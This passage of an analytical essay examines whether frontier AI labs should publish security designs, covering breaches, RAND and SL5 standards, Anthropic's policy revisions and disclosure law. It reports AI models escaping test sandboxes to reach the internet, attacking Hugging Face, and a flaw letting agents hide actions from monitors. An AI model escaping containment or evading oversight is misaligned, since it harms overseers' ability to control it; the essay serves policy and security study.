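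OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements fall into different cells. A commitment to several layers of defense belongs under public domain, the reasoning behind a bandwidth limit under open source, and the limit itself under military secrecy. The Brotli flaw belongs under information sharing, because thousands of organizations needed to know about it to protect themselves and any attacker would need to know about it to exploit it. The maintainers corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released no new version. The correction was public for months while users of the released version remained exposed.

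Swire's second step explains why secrecy works better for some systems than others. He asked how well a defense stops the first attack, how many attacks there will be, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they tell one another, and whether the defender can change the defense between attacks. A hidden trap works well against the first soldier who walks into it, but a secret in software that millions of people own is much weaker, because attackers can test their own copies as often as they like and share the results. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical," because it ranks factors as high or low without giving them numbers. The model can therefore show whether a fact favors secrecy or disclosure, but it can't settle a close case.

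A lab's research cluster is closer to a military system than ordinary software is, because there is only one and outsiders can't install a copy to practice on. Each attempt on the cluster risks discovery, so a thief may get only a few tries. Outside experts can't repair it either, which removes one of the main benefits of open source. Other labs can still borrow ideas from a published design, but METR's comparison covered twelve developers with frontier safety policies, and a group that small could share some details in private.

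The cluster also changes constantly, so an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date quickly, whether it came from a published post or a stolen file. OpenAI called its own 2024 description a "current snapshot." But the changes also introduce mistakes that neither the lab nor the attacker knows about in advance, so no design document would list them. The faulty DNS setting in September 2026 was probably one of these.

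Swire's factors lead to a different conclusion for a model that tries to escape its sandbox. The model already works inside the system, where it can examine its surroundings directly, make many attempts and sometimes exchange messages with other agents. Secrecy therefore protects very little, and a published design adds little to what the model can find for itself. It makes sense for OpenAI to test its containment against agents that know the code while hiding its alarm thresholds from human thieves.

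Swire himself discussed monitoring as an exception. He thought secrecy greatly helps whoever is watching, because people behave differently when they know how the surveillance works. OpenAI followed this reasoning in 2024, when it withheld the details of its detection tools. In August 2026 it published much more about how it watches its models, describing detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI didn't say what the detectors look for or how often they miss something.

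Outsiders who examined OpenAI's internal systems found that this more specific kind of information would matter. The Straits Times reported that in a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The groups published this on October 22. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

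Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, thought Swire was badly mistaken to conclude that there is no necessary difference between protecting computers and protecting buildings. When Swire announced the article on a mailing list for security researchers, Aitel replied that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know whether someone hacked them today. The objection is strong for model weights, because a thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. It also weakens one of Swire's factors, because a lab can't change its defenses in response to an attack it never noticed. This is another reason to keep detection methods secret.

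### Did published designs play a part in known breaches?

The documents covered here were published too late to have helped the hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details about the company's AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. Anthropic published its first architecture post in July 2023, and OpenAI published its own in 2024. OpenAI had written about running Kubernetes at a large scale before the intrusion, but that concerned computing clusters, which the hacker never got into.

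The hacker took conversations among researchers about unreleased technology, which would be far more useful to a rival than a description of the login system. An attacker who gets into a company's chat may also find the exceptions and unfinished work that a published design leaves out.

The Mythos Preview case is closer to what people fear. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would release the model to a limited number of companies and withhold it from the public because of its hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. The source was one unnamed person, but the account included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group used the model regularly, though not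 for cyberattacks.

One member of the group worked for a contractor that Anthropic used, and reportedly had credentials that helped the group get in. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training services. Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond the vendor's environment (The Next Web, 2026).

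This case is good evidence that knowing how a lab does things can help an intruder. The group knew a specific organizational habit, which it reportedly learned from material stolen from a supplier, not from anything Anthropic had published. The contractor's access probably mattered more, because knowing the right location would have been of little use without a way in. The case supports keeping such habits private, but it is much weaker evidence against publishing a rule like two-party control, which would have made the group's task look harder.

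The AI models that carried out breaches in 2026 were already inside the test environment. The one that got online in September found its route by trial and error when its search tool gave poor results, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). These models could have learned from a published architecture that OpenAI used a list of approved connections, but they could also discover that by sending a request. No public account of these incidents mentions a security post helping the models.

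### What the missing evidence can and cannot show

So far, no documented breach of a frontier lab has been traced to a published design. The known cases have simpler explanations, which are a compromised account, an unknown software flaw and a configuration mistake. An intruder who has a contractor's credentials, for example, has little need for a description of the lab's architecture. This counts against the claim that published designs are a major cause of break-ins.

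A lack of known cases would be only weak evidence against the idea that published designs sometimes help attackers. Reading a public web page leaves no trace that a lab could connect to a later attack, and intruders rarely explain how they prepared. Even a careful investigation may find how an intruder got in but not what they had read beforehand.

There are also very few cases. Suppose investigators had firmly ruled out help from a published design in three breaches. The share of all breaches in which published designs help could still be as high as 63 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because at that share, three breaches in a row without such help would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out any share above 5 percent would take 59 breaches without such help. The calculation also assumes that the known breaches are typical of all breaches,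 which they almost certainly aren't.

*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board but not the public. The company believed the hacker had no connection to a foreign government and didn't alert the FBI, Fortune (2024) reported. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later, from anonymous sources. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, responded to the breach with a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

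*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted report on securing American AI research, claims that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. Public evidence can't confirm this, and the lack of a publicly known breach doesn't refute it, because a successful spy would try to leave no sign. If the claim were true, published designs would be even less useful to China, since it could already see the real systems, and would mainly help criminals and smaller states, which have no one inside.

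Outdated details in a published design could help investigators tell whether an intruder had used it. An intruder who relied on an old design might look for a product that the lab had since replaced, or time an attack around a limit that the lab had since changed. If the lab recorded such a mistake, it would have some evidence that the intruder had worked from an old description, but it would still have to establish whether that description came from a public post, a supplier or a leak.

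## From company documents to shared standards

A lab gives up some secrecy when it publishes a design, so it matters whether other defenders benefit. One way to find out is to look for traces of the published designs in later standards. OpenAI's post of May 3, 2024 is a good starting point because OpenAI addressed it to the whole industry and named six measures that it thought needed research and investment.

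### What became of OpenAI's six measures

OpenAI explained that weights are harder to protect than other valuable files because they are useful only while loaded on servers, so a lab can't keep them offline. Organizations that issue web certificates, by contrast, can keep their master keys permanently offline and split them among several people, and cryptocurrency owners can also keep their keys offline.

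| Measure | What exists at the end of 2026 | Visible link to OpenAI's post |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI accelerators | Commercial chips with a confidential mode and several services that use them | None. NVIDIA described its H100 chip's confidential mode in August 2023 |
| Network and tenant isolation | OpenAI's offline training environment and a draft standard for air-gapped networks | OpenAI's own systems |
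| Operational and physical security for data centers | Drafts from NIST (the U.S. standards agency) and the SL5 Task Force, and a RAND design | None in the SL5 draft, which relies on government rules for secure buildings |
| AI-specific audit and compliance programs | RAND's control list for SL3 and early NIST drafts | None, though OpenAI belongs to one of the industry groups in this field |
| AI for cyber defense | Models that review code, analyze security logs and attack their own lab's sandboxes | OpenAI's own practice and its grants to outside researchers |
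| Resilience, redundancy and research | Designs with several layers, and public research on breaking confidential computing | None |

Trusted computing has advanced the most outside OpenAI. In 2024 the company wanted accelerators that could prove their identity and keep weights encrypted until they reached the chip. Commercial hardware can now do both, but Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft SL5 standard, found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a trusted execution environment on the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Current chips also can't prevent composition attacks, in which a compromised server runs approved operations in an order that leaks data. Firmware could check the order of operations, as it does in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. A lab could instead combine a whole workload into one program and verify that program. This approach doesn't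 require the chip maker's help but may be harder to build.

OpenAI cut off live internet access for all frontier models in training only after the Hugging Face incident, more than two years after its post advising isolation. Publishing the advice evidently wasn't enough to make the company follow it quickly.

The clearest reuse of the post is by OpenAI itself, which linked to it in its security document for OpenAI for Countries. For AI-specific standards, the post cited two projects that were already under way. One was by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group on whose AI committee OpenAI sat, and the other was NIST's AI additions to its guidance on secure software. OpenAI may still have influenced chip makers and cloud companies, because a large customer's public requests matter in private negotiations, but there would be little public evidence of this.

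### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

On August 25, 2026, RAND followed its 2024 benchmarks with a much more specific document for one security level. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* contains 262 controls that protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

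Many entries in that catalog are templates in which NIST states a rule and leaves blanks for the details, such as which programs a company allows or how often it reviews the list. Anyone adapting the catalog chooses an entry, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for the new setting. For example, NIST's control CM-7(5) permits only listed programs to run. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 version applies it to the machines that hold the most sensitive weights and prohibits interactive coding there, so engineers must get their code tested and signed before it runs.

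RAND's list has 262 controls for 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, or eight or nine per vector, although one control can help against several. RAND's 2024 report had 38 vectors, but eight were a serious threat only from state attackers. That leaves 30, so RAND's view of the threats below state level has probably changed little. A security team can assign, schedule and check off each control, which it couldn't do with a general aim such as stopping insiders.

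RAND designed the controls to be adopted gradually over six to twelve months. A lab that started on the day of publication would finish in late February 2027 at the earliest, unless it already had much of the list in place. By the end of 2026 the list had no meaningful track record, so its value depends on RAND's reasoning and on NIST's long experience with the underlying controls.

The list concerns weights. For algorithmic secrets, RAND has proposed a separate scale of five levels, but it is descriptive and doesn't prescribe controls.

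### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit founded in March 2025 to prepare for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. Its technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center operators. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029, labs could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to plan, so version 0.1 of its standard, published in March 2026, mainly covers what labs can't add quickly.

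Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Their main use case is a lab close to fully automating its AI research. The lab in their design has:

- **An air-gapped network** for developing, training and internally using models. It can link several buildings over encrypted lines, each protected by two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.
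- **Weight Enclaves** inside that network, which are the only places where systems can directly access the most sensitive weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only approved, signed code.
- **A hardware cap** on the data that can leave each enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.
- **Specially constructed rooms** around all of the network's equipment, built to U.S. intelligence standards, with no wireless devices and at least two authorized people present.

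Labs have operated very differently. In *Security*, a talk on data center security, the standard's lead author said that labs sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

The hardware cap builds on the idea behind Anthropic's 2025 bandwidth limit. The Task Force suggests processing a model's output inside the enclave, so less has to leave. If a model writes nine tokens of private reasoning for every token of its answer, deleting the reasoning before it leaves would cut the outbound text by 90 percent, and the lab could set its cap ten times lower without delaying answers. The Task Force hasn't yet settled on thresholds, and Anthropic didn't give other labs a number either.

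The costs are high, and training one model across several distant sites may not be feasible if large transfers have to travel on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues want suggestions for workarounds. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect poisoned training data. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its facilities, and the Task Force isn't sure how much that would be worth.

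### RAND's secure inference data centers

RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, it concluded that a narrow form of SL5 can be built today with proven technologies. This form applies to data centers that run finished models and protect them from the most advanced states.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that physically allow data to move in only one direction. An inference service has to receive questions and send answers, so it needs separate routes in and out, and engineers can apply different checks to each. RAND also relies on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a component follows its specification. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, which helps explain why RAND keeps features to a minimum. It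 applies the approach from the overall concept down to the circuits.

The facility has few connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ordinary chatbot company that updates its software every week would struggle to use it. The design protects only trained models, while most labs' weights are more exposed during research. The phrase "proven technologies" refers to the individual parts, not the whole facility, since RAND was still recommending that others start detailed design and build prototypes.

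### Where the standards come from

The SL5 draft has 30 references, which fall into these groups:

| Type of source | Number |
|---|---|
| U.S. government standards, rules and guidance | 19 |
| Academic papers | 3 |
| NVIDIA documents | 2 |
| The Task Force's own documents | 2 |
| Lab leaders' statements about future AI capabilities | 2 |
| RAND's 2024 report | 1 |
| Industry paper on confidential computing | 1 |
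| Security designs published by AI labs | 0 |

Thiergart and colleagues use the two statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic to show that automated AI research may be near. They don't cite either company for a security control.

The other main source is conversations with experts, including people at the labs, which RAND relied on for its 2024 report. Mitch and colleagues combined interviews with a literature review and case studies of seven U.S. compliance systems, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) applied a hazard analysis method to a data center facing a state attacker and found that accurate refinement required subject experts.

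The Task Force's acknowledgments list the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. The Task Force cautions that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. These people know their systems in far more detail than any company has published. Some authors also link several of the documents. Henry Alexander Bradley co-wrote both RAND's 2024 report and the 2025 report by Mitch and colleagues, and Dan Lahav connects the 2024 report with Irregular's confidential inference paper.

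RAND's influence on the companies is easier to trace than their influence on RAND. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its own policy. METR's template for developers' policies, *Safety and Security Framework*, sets RAND's SL3 goals as the minimum for security. RAND also recommended a hardware cap on data leaving weight storage a year before Anthropic reported its bandwidth limits, though that doesn't prove Anthropic got the idea from RAND.

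Citations probably understate what published designs have contributed. An engineer may learn of a practice from a company's post, find the same rule in a government standard, and cite the standard because it has more authority. But NIST's catalog already included two-party control in 2020, three years before Anthropic published its version. For rules like this, the labs contributed mainly by showing that an AI company could use them.

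### Two-party approval as a sentence and as a control

One rule shows the practical difference between a company's statement and a control. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to storage holding weights required multi-party approval. The matching control in the NIST catalog from which RAND adapted its SL3 list is AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization." The Task Force reproduced NIST's text and added to it for SL5, so a lab aiming at SL3 might not need all of the additions.

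| Question | OpenAI, June 2024 | NIST's control | The Task Force's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions need approval? | Opening storage that holds weights | Each organization writes its own list | The list should emphasize operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys |
| Who approves? | More than one person, chosen under the resource's policy | Two authorized people | At least one must hold the highest of five clearance levels |
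| How does the system enforce this? | AccessManager sends requests to approvers | Not specified | An approval workflow, or a key split among several people |
| What reduces collusion? | Not mentioned | Organizations consider rotating approvers | Deeper vetting for people with more access, including interviews with references |
| What happens in an emergency? | Not mentioned | Organizations consider the danger of delay when public safety is at risk | None |
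| When does access end? | When the permission expires, unless renewed | Not covered by this control | None in this control |

The reference to encryption keys covers a case that OpenAI's sentence leaves out. Someone with a copy of the encrypted file and the right key doesn't need access to the storage, so a rule that covers only the storage wouldn't stop them. Splitting the key also helps protect against an intruder who takes over the approval software, because no single person or program then holds the whole key. But a split key is awkward for a model in daily use, as OpenAI's comparison with offline master keys suggests, because servers need the key whenever they load the weights.

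NIST's point about emergencies matters for containment. Requiring two approvals makes sense for copying a model, but requiring them to shut one down would slow the response to an escape. A lab that required two approvals for every powerful command could therefore make itself less safe.

The control doesn't specify whether the person requesting access can be one of the two approvers, or what an approver has to check. OpenAI's sentence about expiry is more specific than this control, so a lab would do best to use both.

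A control list can be vague. RAND's broader AI security guide includes a control to encrypt weights and "restrict access to authorized personnel only," which gives a security team little more than a typical company post would. AC-3(2) is useful because it requires an organization to decide which actions the control covers, and the Task Force narrowed that choice.

### NIST and the industry groups

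NIST is also adapting its own catalog for AI, through optional sets of changes called control overlays. It published a concept paper for comment on August 14, 2025. NIST planned to cover one use case at a time and to issue its first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. By January 2026 it had an annotated outline for organizations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. It accepted comments for the public draft until mid-February.

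The outline is poorly suited to preventing the theft of frontier weights. NIST (2026) assumes a system with moderate security impact that already meets the corresponding set of basic controls. This is reasonable for many businesses, but RAND and the Task Force consider far more serious threats. NIST's separate draft guideline on AI data centers is more relevant to the labs. It sets out a reference architecture, the main threats and possible solutions.

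The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains why frontier AI data centers may need their own security standards. They hold model weights, algorithms and training data in one place, which makes them targets for capable states and skilled insiders. Standards written for ordinary business hosting may not address attackers this capable.

Industry groups could also write detailed controls. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommended that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by leading AI developers, agree on the most important activities and write a detailed catalog for them. For weight security, the most detailed catalogs described here came from RAND and the Task Force instead. The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, works on subjects that affect far more companies than the theft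 of frontier weights does, such as software supply chains and AI agents.

Mitch and colleagues rated an industry-led certification program medium-low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply. They expected an industry body to relax its requirements to attract members, but thought its members would understand the operational problems and might follow the rules more sincerely. They rated government-enforced standards high on both measures, but also the most burdensome for companies.

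They also used the existing programs to identify four things a working system needs: an institution to run it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. RAND's SL3 list supplies the requirements. A lab can adopt the list now, but it includes no way to make the lab do so or to show customers whether it has.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), released in September 2026 by the confidential computing company OPAQUE, includes a preview specification, a Python software kit and a public suite of 91 tests, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, says "WCM protects the model from the customer." OPAQUE built it for model developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own servers.

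A developer encrypts the weights and signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt them. A key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation meets those conditions, much like the key server in the 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Each release covers a single launch of the protected program.

A developer can also withdraw access later. This can stop the broker from releasing the key again, but it can't recover weights that someone has already copied out of the protected machine.

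OpenAI proposed something similar in 2024, with model weights that only authorized parties' accelerators could decrypt. OPAQUE may have arrived at the design independently, because releasing keys after attestation is a standard use of confidential computing. OPAQUE contributes a common format and code that other companies can try.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the accelerator. Developers whose implementations pass all of them still have to test the machines they plan to use.

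Like other attestation-based systems, the standard can't detect a signature made with a key that an attacker has extracted from the hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges the problem and refers users to research on physical attacks. Help Net Security didn't mention any frontier lab that had adopted the standard.

### Principles, control lists and code

Control lists have contributed the most to shared standards so far. OpenAI's six measures are sensible areas for investment, but a company could agree with all six without changing anything. RAND's SL3 list sets out specific tasks, and the Task Force's draft states which machines a rule covers and what a lab must order years ahead. Both build on a catalog that many security teams already know, so they can reuse existing procedures and evidence.

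Code is easier to test than a control list and quicker to reuse. It has had a large effect on the labs' defenses, but mostly through general-purpose projects. OpenAI's 2024 clusters depended on Kubernetes and gVisor, both of which Google had open-sourced. The Weight Custody Manifest is too new and incomplete to have had a comparable effect, and it covers only what happens when a machine requests a key. If frontier labs adopt it and test it on real hardware, it could become more valuable than a written control on the same subject, because developers and customers could run the same checks.

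The labs' own documents may contribute more to the next round of standards, especially on models that attack or escape from their environment. The Task Force's draft treats such models as a form of insider threat but has no measures specific to them, and Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions to address the problem more directly. OpenAI's 2026 posts describe a stored copy of the web, tests by agents that know the source code, and a configuration mistake that defeated an earlier design. An outside standards group would have struggled to learn any of this from government manuals written before such models existed.

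## How outsiders check the published claims

Outsiders can test what a lab writes about its security in four ways. They can read the text closely for exclusions and changes of wording, compare it with what an incident later revealed, rely on an independent auditor or tester who has seen the systems, or use technical verification, in which hardware reports what software a machine is running. Close reading is the easiest, since anyone can do it without the lab's help. It shows what the lab has promised, but gives little evidence of whether the lab keeps the promise.

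### Anthropic's change of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" in its log of policy versions. The earlier footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

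Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. Two kinds of capability could trigger the standard. For models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, the company worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request, than from theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model didn't change the risk much. For models that can do a junior researcher's work, it worried mainly that the model would sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft.

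Critics disputed both points. A thief might take a model for commercial reasons, and the copy could then spread to people with worse intentions. A lab can't patch a stolen copy the way it can patch a jailbreak. A less careful developer could also use a stolen research model to speed up its own work. Criminals often get in by hijacking an employee's account, so a company that can't stop an employee from stealing a model may not be able to stop criminals either. Anthropic still listed criminal groups as attackers it had to stop.

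How much the change mattered depends on how many employees it excluded, and Anthropic gave no number. Its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included research tools that work without direct access to the weights, which would keep the number small. The number would be large if most technical staff could request access.

Critics also suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because it couldn't meet the old one in time. The company may instead have met the old rule through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or changed its mind about the threat. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, but they could see the change because Anthropic published the new version with the edits marked.

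### The dispute over cloud partners

Six months later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, used the same standard to argue that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. The standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have one.
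2. Customers can use Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to a server. It could alter access logs or redirect network traffic to hide what it was doing.
4. A competent team with physical access could read the decrypted weights from the server's memory. Habryka cited Anthropic's confidential inference paper, most of whose recommendations weren't standard practice in data centers.

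Habryka thought the policy's exclusion of about ten highly resourced non-state groups didn't help Anthropic. He argued that the theft he described needed no undisclosed software flaw, and that if Amazon and Google were skilled enough to be excluded, so were far more than ten other organizations. He objected that the policy promised something Anthropic wasn't doing, though he didn't consider the company's choice especially reckless.

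Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company had extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka's summary of a later message, Clinton pointed to the May 2025 footnote as the answer. The two replies are compatible if Anthropic applies the same controls everywhere but never intended them to stop an attacker like this one. They don't make clear whether the company believes it could stop the theft or believes it doesn't have to.

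Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, considered Habryka's scenario out of scope. He counted people at partner companies as "insiders," citing a U.S. government page on insider threats. He argued that anyone with authorized access is hard to defend against, and that a company already has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was at roughly its current level. At that level, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups.

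Habryka answered that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, not the 50 to 100 he and others had assumed. Karnofsky explained that he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He said he had asked around but still wasn't sure why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights."

His clarification weakened the defense based on the footnote. Data center staff who can touch a server but aren't authorized to see the weights would not be among the insiders the footnote excludes, so Anthropic would have to stop them. The exchange ended with Karnofsky saying he thought they would find it difficult to get the weights out, though he wasn't confident, and that his impression was that Anthropic did meet its standard.

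Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic's policy attaches the footnote to the words "internal employees," which are a separate item from corporate espionage teams in the list of attackers. The same standard requires the company to document how models in a partner's environment meet its criteria, so Anthropic evidently expected the standard to apply there.

His factual case is weaker. He inferred where the weights were from the regions where Claude was sold, and he had no inside knowledge of how the partners' servers were set up or what the contracts required. He also thought the theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. Evidence that could settle the matter, such as Anthropic's documentation for each partner, isn't public.

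### The 2026 rewrite

Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Instead, Anthropic rewrote the whole document, effective February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

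Anthropic dropped this, arguing that one company can't control the overall risk. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It also found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

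Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, drops the 2025 list of attackers. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that developers make a strong case that theft of the weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more dangerous. Habryka's question of whether Anthropic can keep its promise to stop a corporate espionage team no longer applies, because the policy no longer mentions such teams.

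In a new passage on rivals, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Google, which hosts Claude and also competes with it, could qualify, but no such regime exists yet.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company can always convince itself with its own argument if it cares enough about the release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, he credited Anthropic with announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep its earlier promises, but said people had relied on those promises and that breaking them made it harder to trust the company in future.

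The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. The first, in February 2026, had about two pages on the security of model weights, and its table of contents marks one appendix as redacted. The August edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

That edition disclosed a failure that outsiders could not have found by reading Anthropic's documents, however closely. Anthropic runs filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where people rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges through this access.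 The failure concerned misuse, not theft, but it began with the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic had described in detail in May 2025. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he still takes such documents seriously but no longer literally.

### OpenAI's claims before and after the summer of 2026

An incident can show what a lab's published claims left out. In response to an attack on Hugging Face by models it was testing, OpenAI published a list of changes on August 18, 2026. Outsiders can compare this list with OpenAI's earlier statements to see which gaps were already visible.

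| Subject | What OpenAI wrote in 2024 and 2025 | What it changed by August 2026 | Could a careful reader have seen the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | gVisor isolates some higher-risk tasks | Stronger sandboxes for all untrusted or model-written code | Yes. "Some" meant that other tasks ran without it |
| Attackers | Theft of weights and secrets is the main concern, with no attackers named | Controls also have to contain OpenAI's own models | Yes. The 2024 post didn't discuss a model as the attacker |
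| Outbound traffic | Only approved destinations | One compromised service must not open a route to the internet | Partly. A reader could ask what the approved services could themselves connect to |
| Standing privilege | Minimal, time-limited access is a goal | Fewer standing privileges | Partly. A goal isn't a finished control |
| Monitoring | The company has detection tools but withholds the details | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | No |

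None of the earlier statements in the table turned out to be false. For example, OpenAI had said it used gVisor for some tasks, and it did. Readers of any such post can usefully ask which systems a control covers, whether it is already running, and who can make exceptions. OpenAI's 2024 post answered these questions only in part, and most of the changes in August 2026 widened a control's coverage.

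Its December 2025 statement on cyber resilience was even harder to test, because it listed layers of defense without specifying where any of them applied. Companies have a reason to avoid specific claims, since outsiders can check more of what they contain and any errors found could embarrass the company.

OpenAI's policy also had a gap that outsiders could see. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of a model that reached the Critical cyber level until it had specified safeguards for that level, but OpenAI had not written any. Anyone who read the framework could have asked what those safeguards would be and how long they would take to write. Sixteen months later, with Astra possibly close to the threshold, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them, eWeek reported.

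Only OpenAI knew which runs its monitors missed. Incidents test only the part of a system that fails, so outsiders learned a great deal from the events of 2026 about OpenAI's sandboxes but almost nothing about whether two people really approve each request for its weights.

### What the law makes public

Since 2025, governments have started to require some of this information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. The framework must also cover risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

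Companies may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company can therefore comply by disclosing only general practices, as long as it follows them.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless they are made in good faith. This gives published claims legal weight they lacked in 2024. It may also encourage vaguer writing, since a promise of "egress controls" is harder to break than a promise to limit bandwidth to 10 megabits per second.

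The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories define a "Security Goal," a term xAI also uses for its list of attackers. They give their full framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. METR (2025) offers developers a template with sections on security measures and independent outside assessors. Using it would make the companies' documents easier to compare.

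| Rule | What becomes public about security | What a company may withhold | Who can see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
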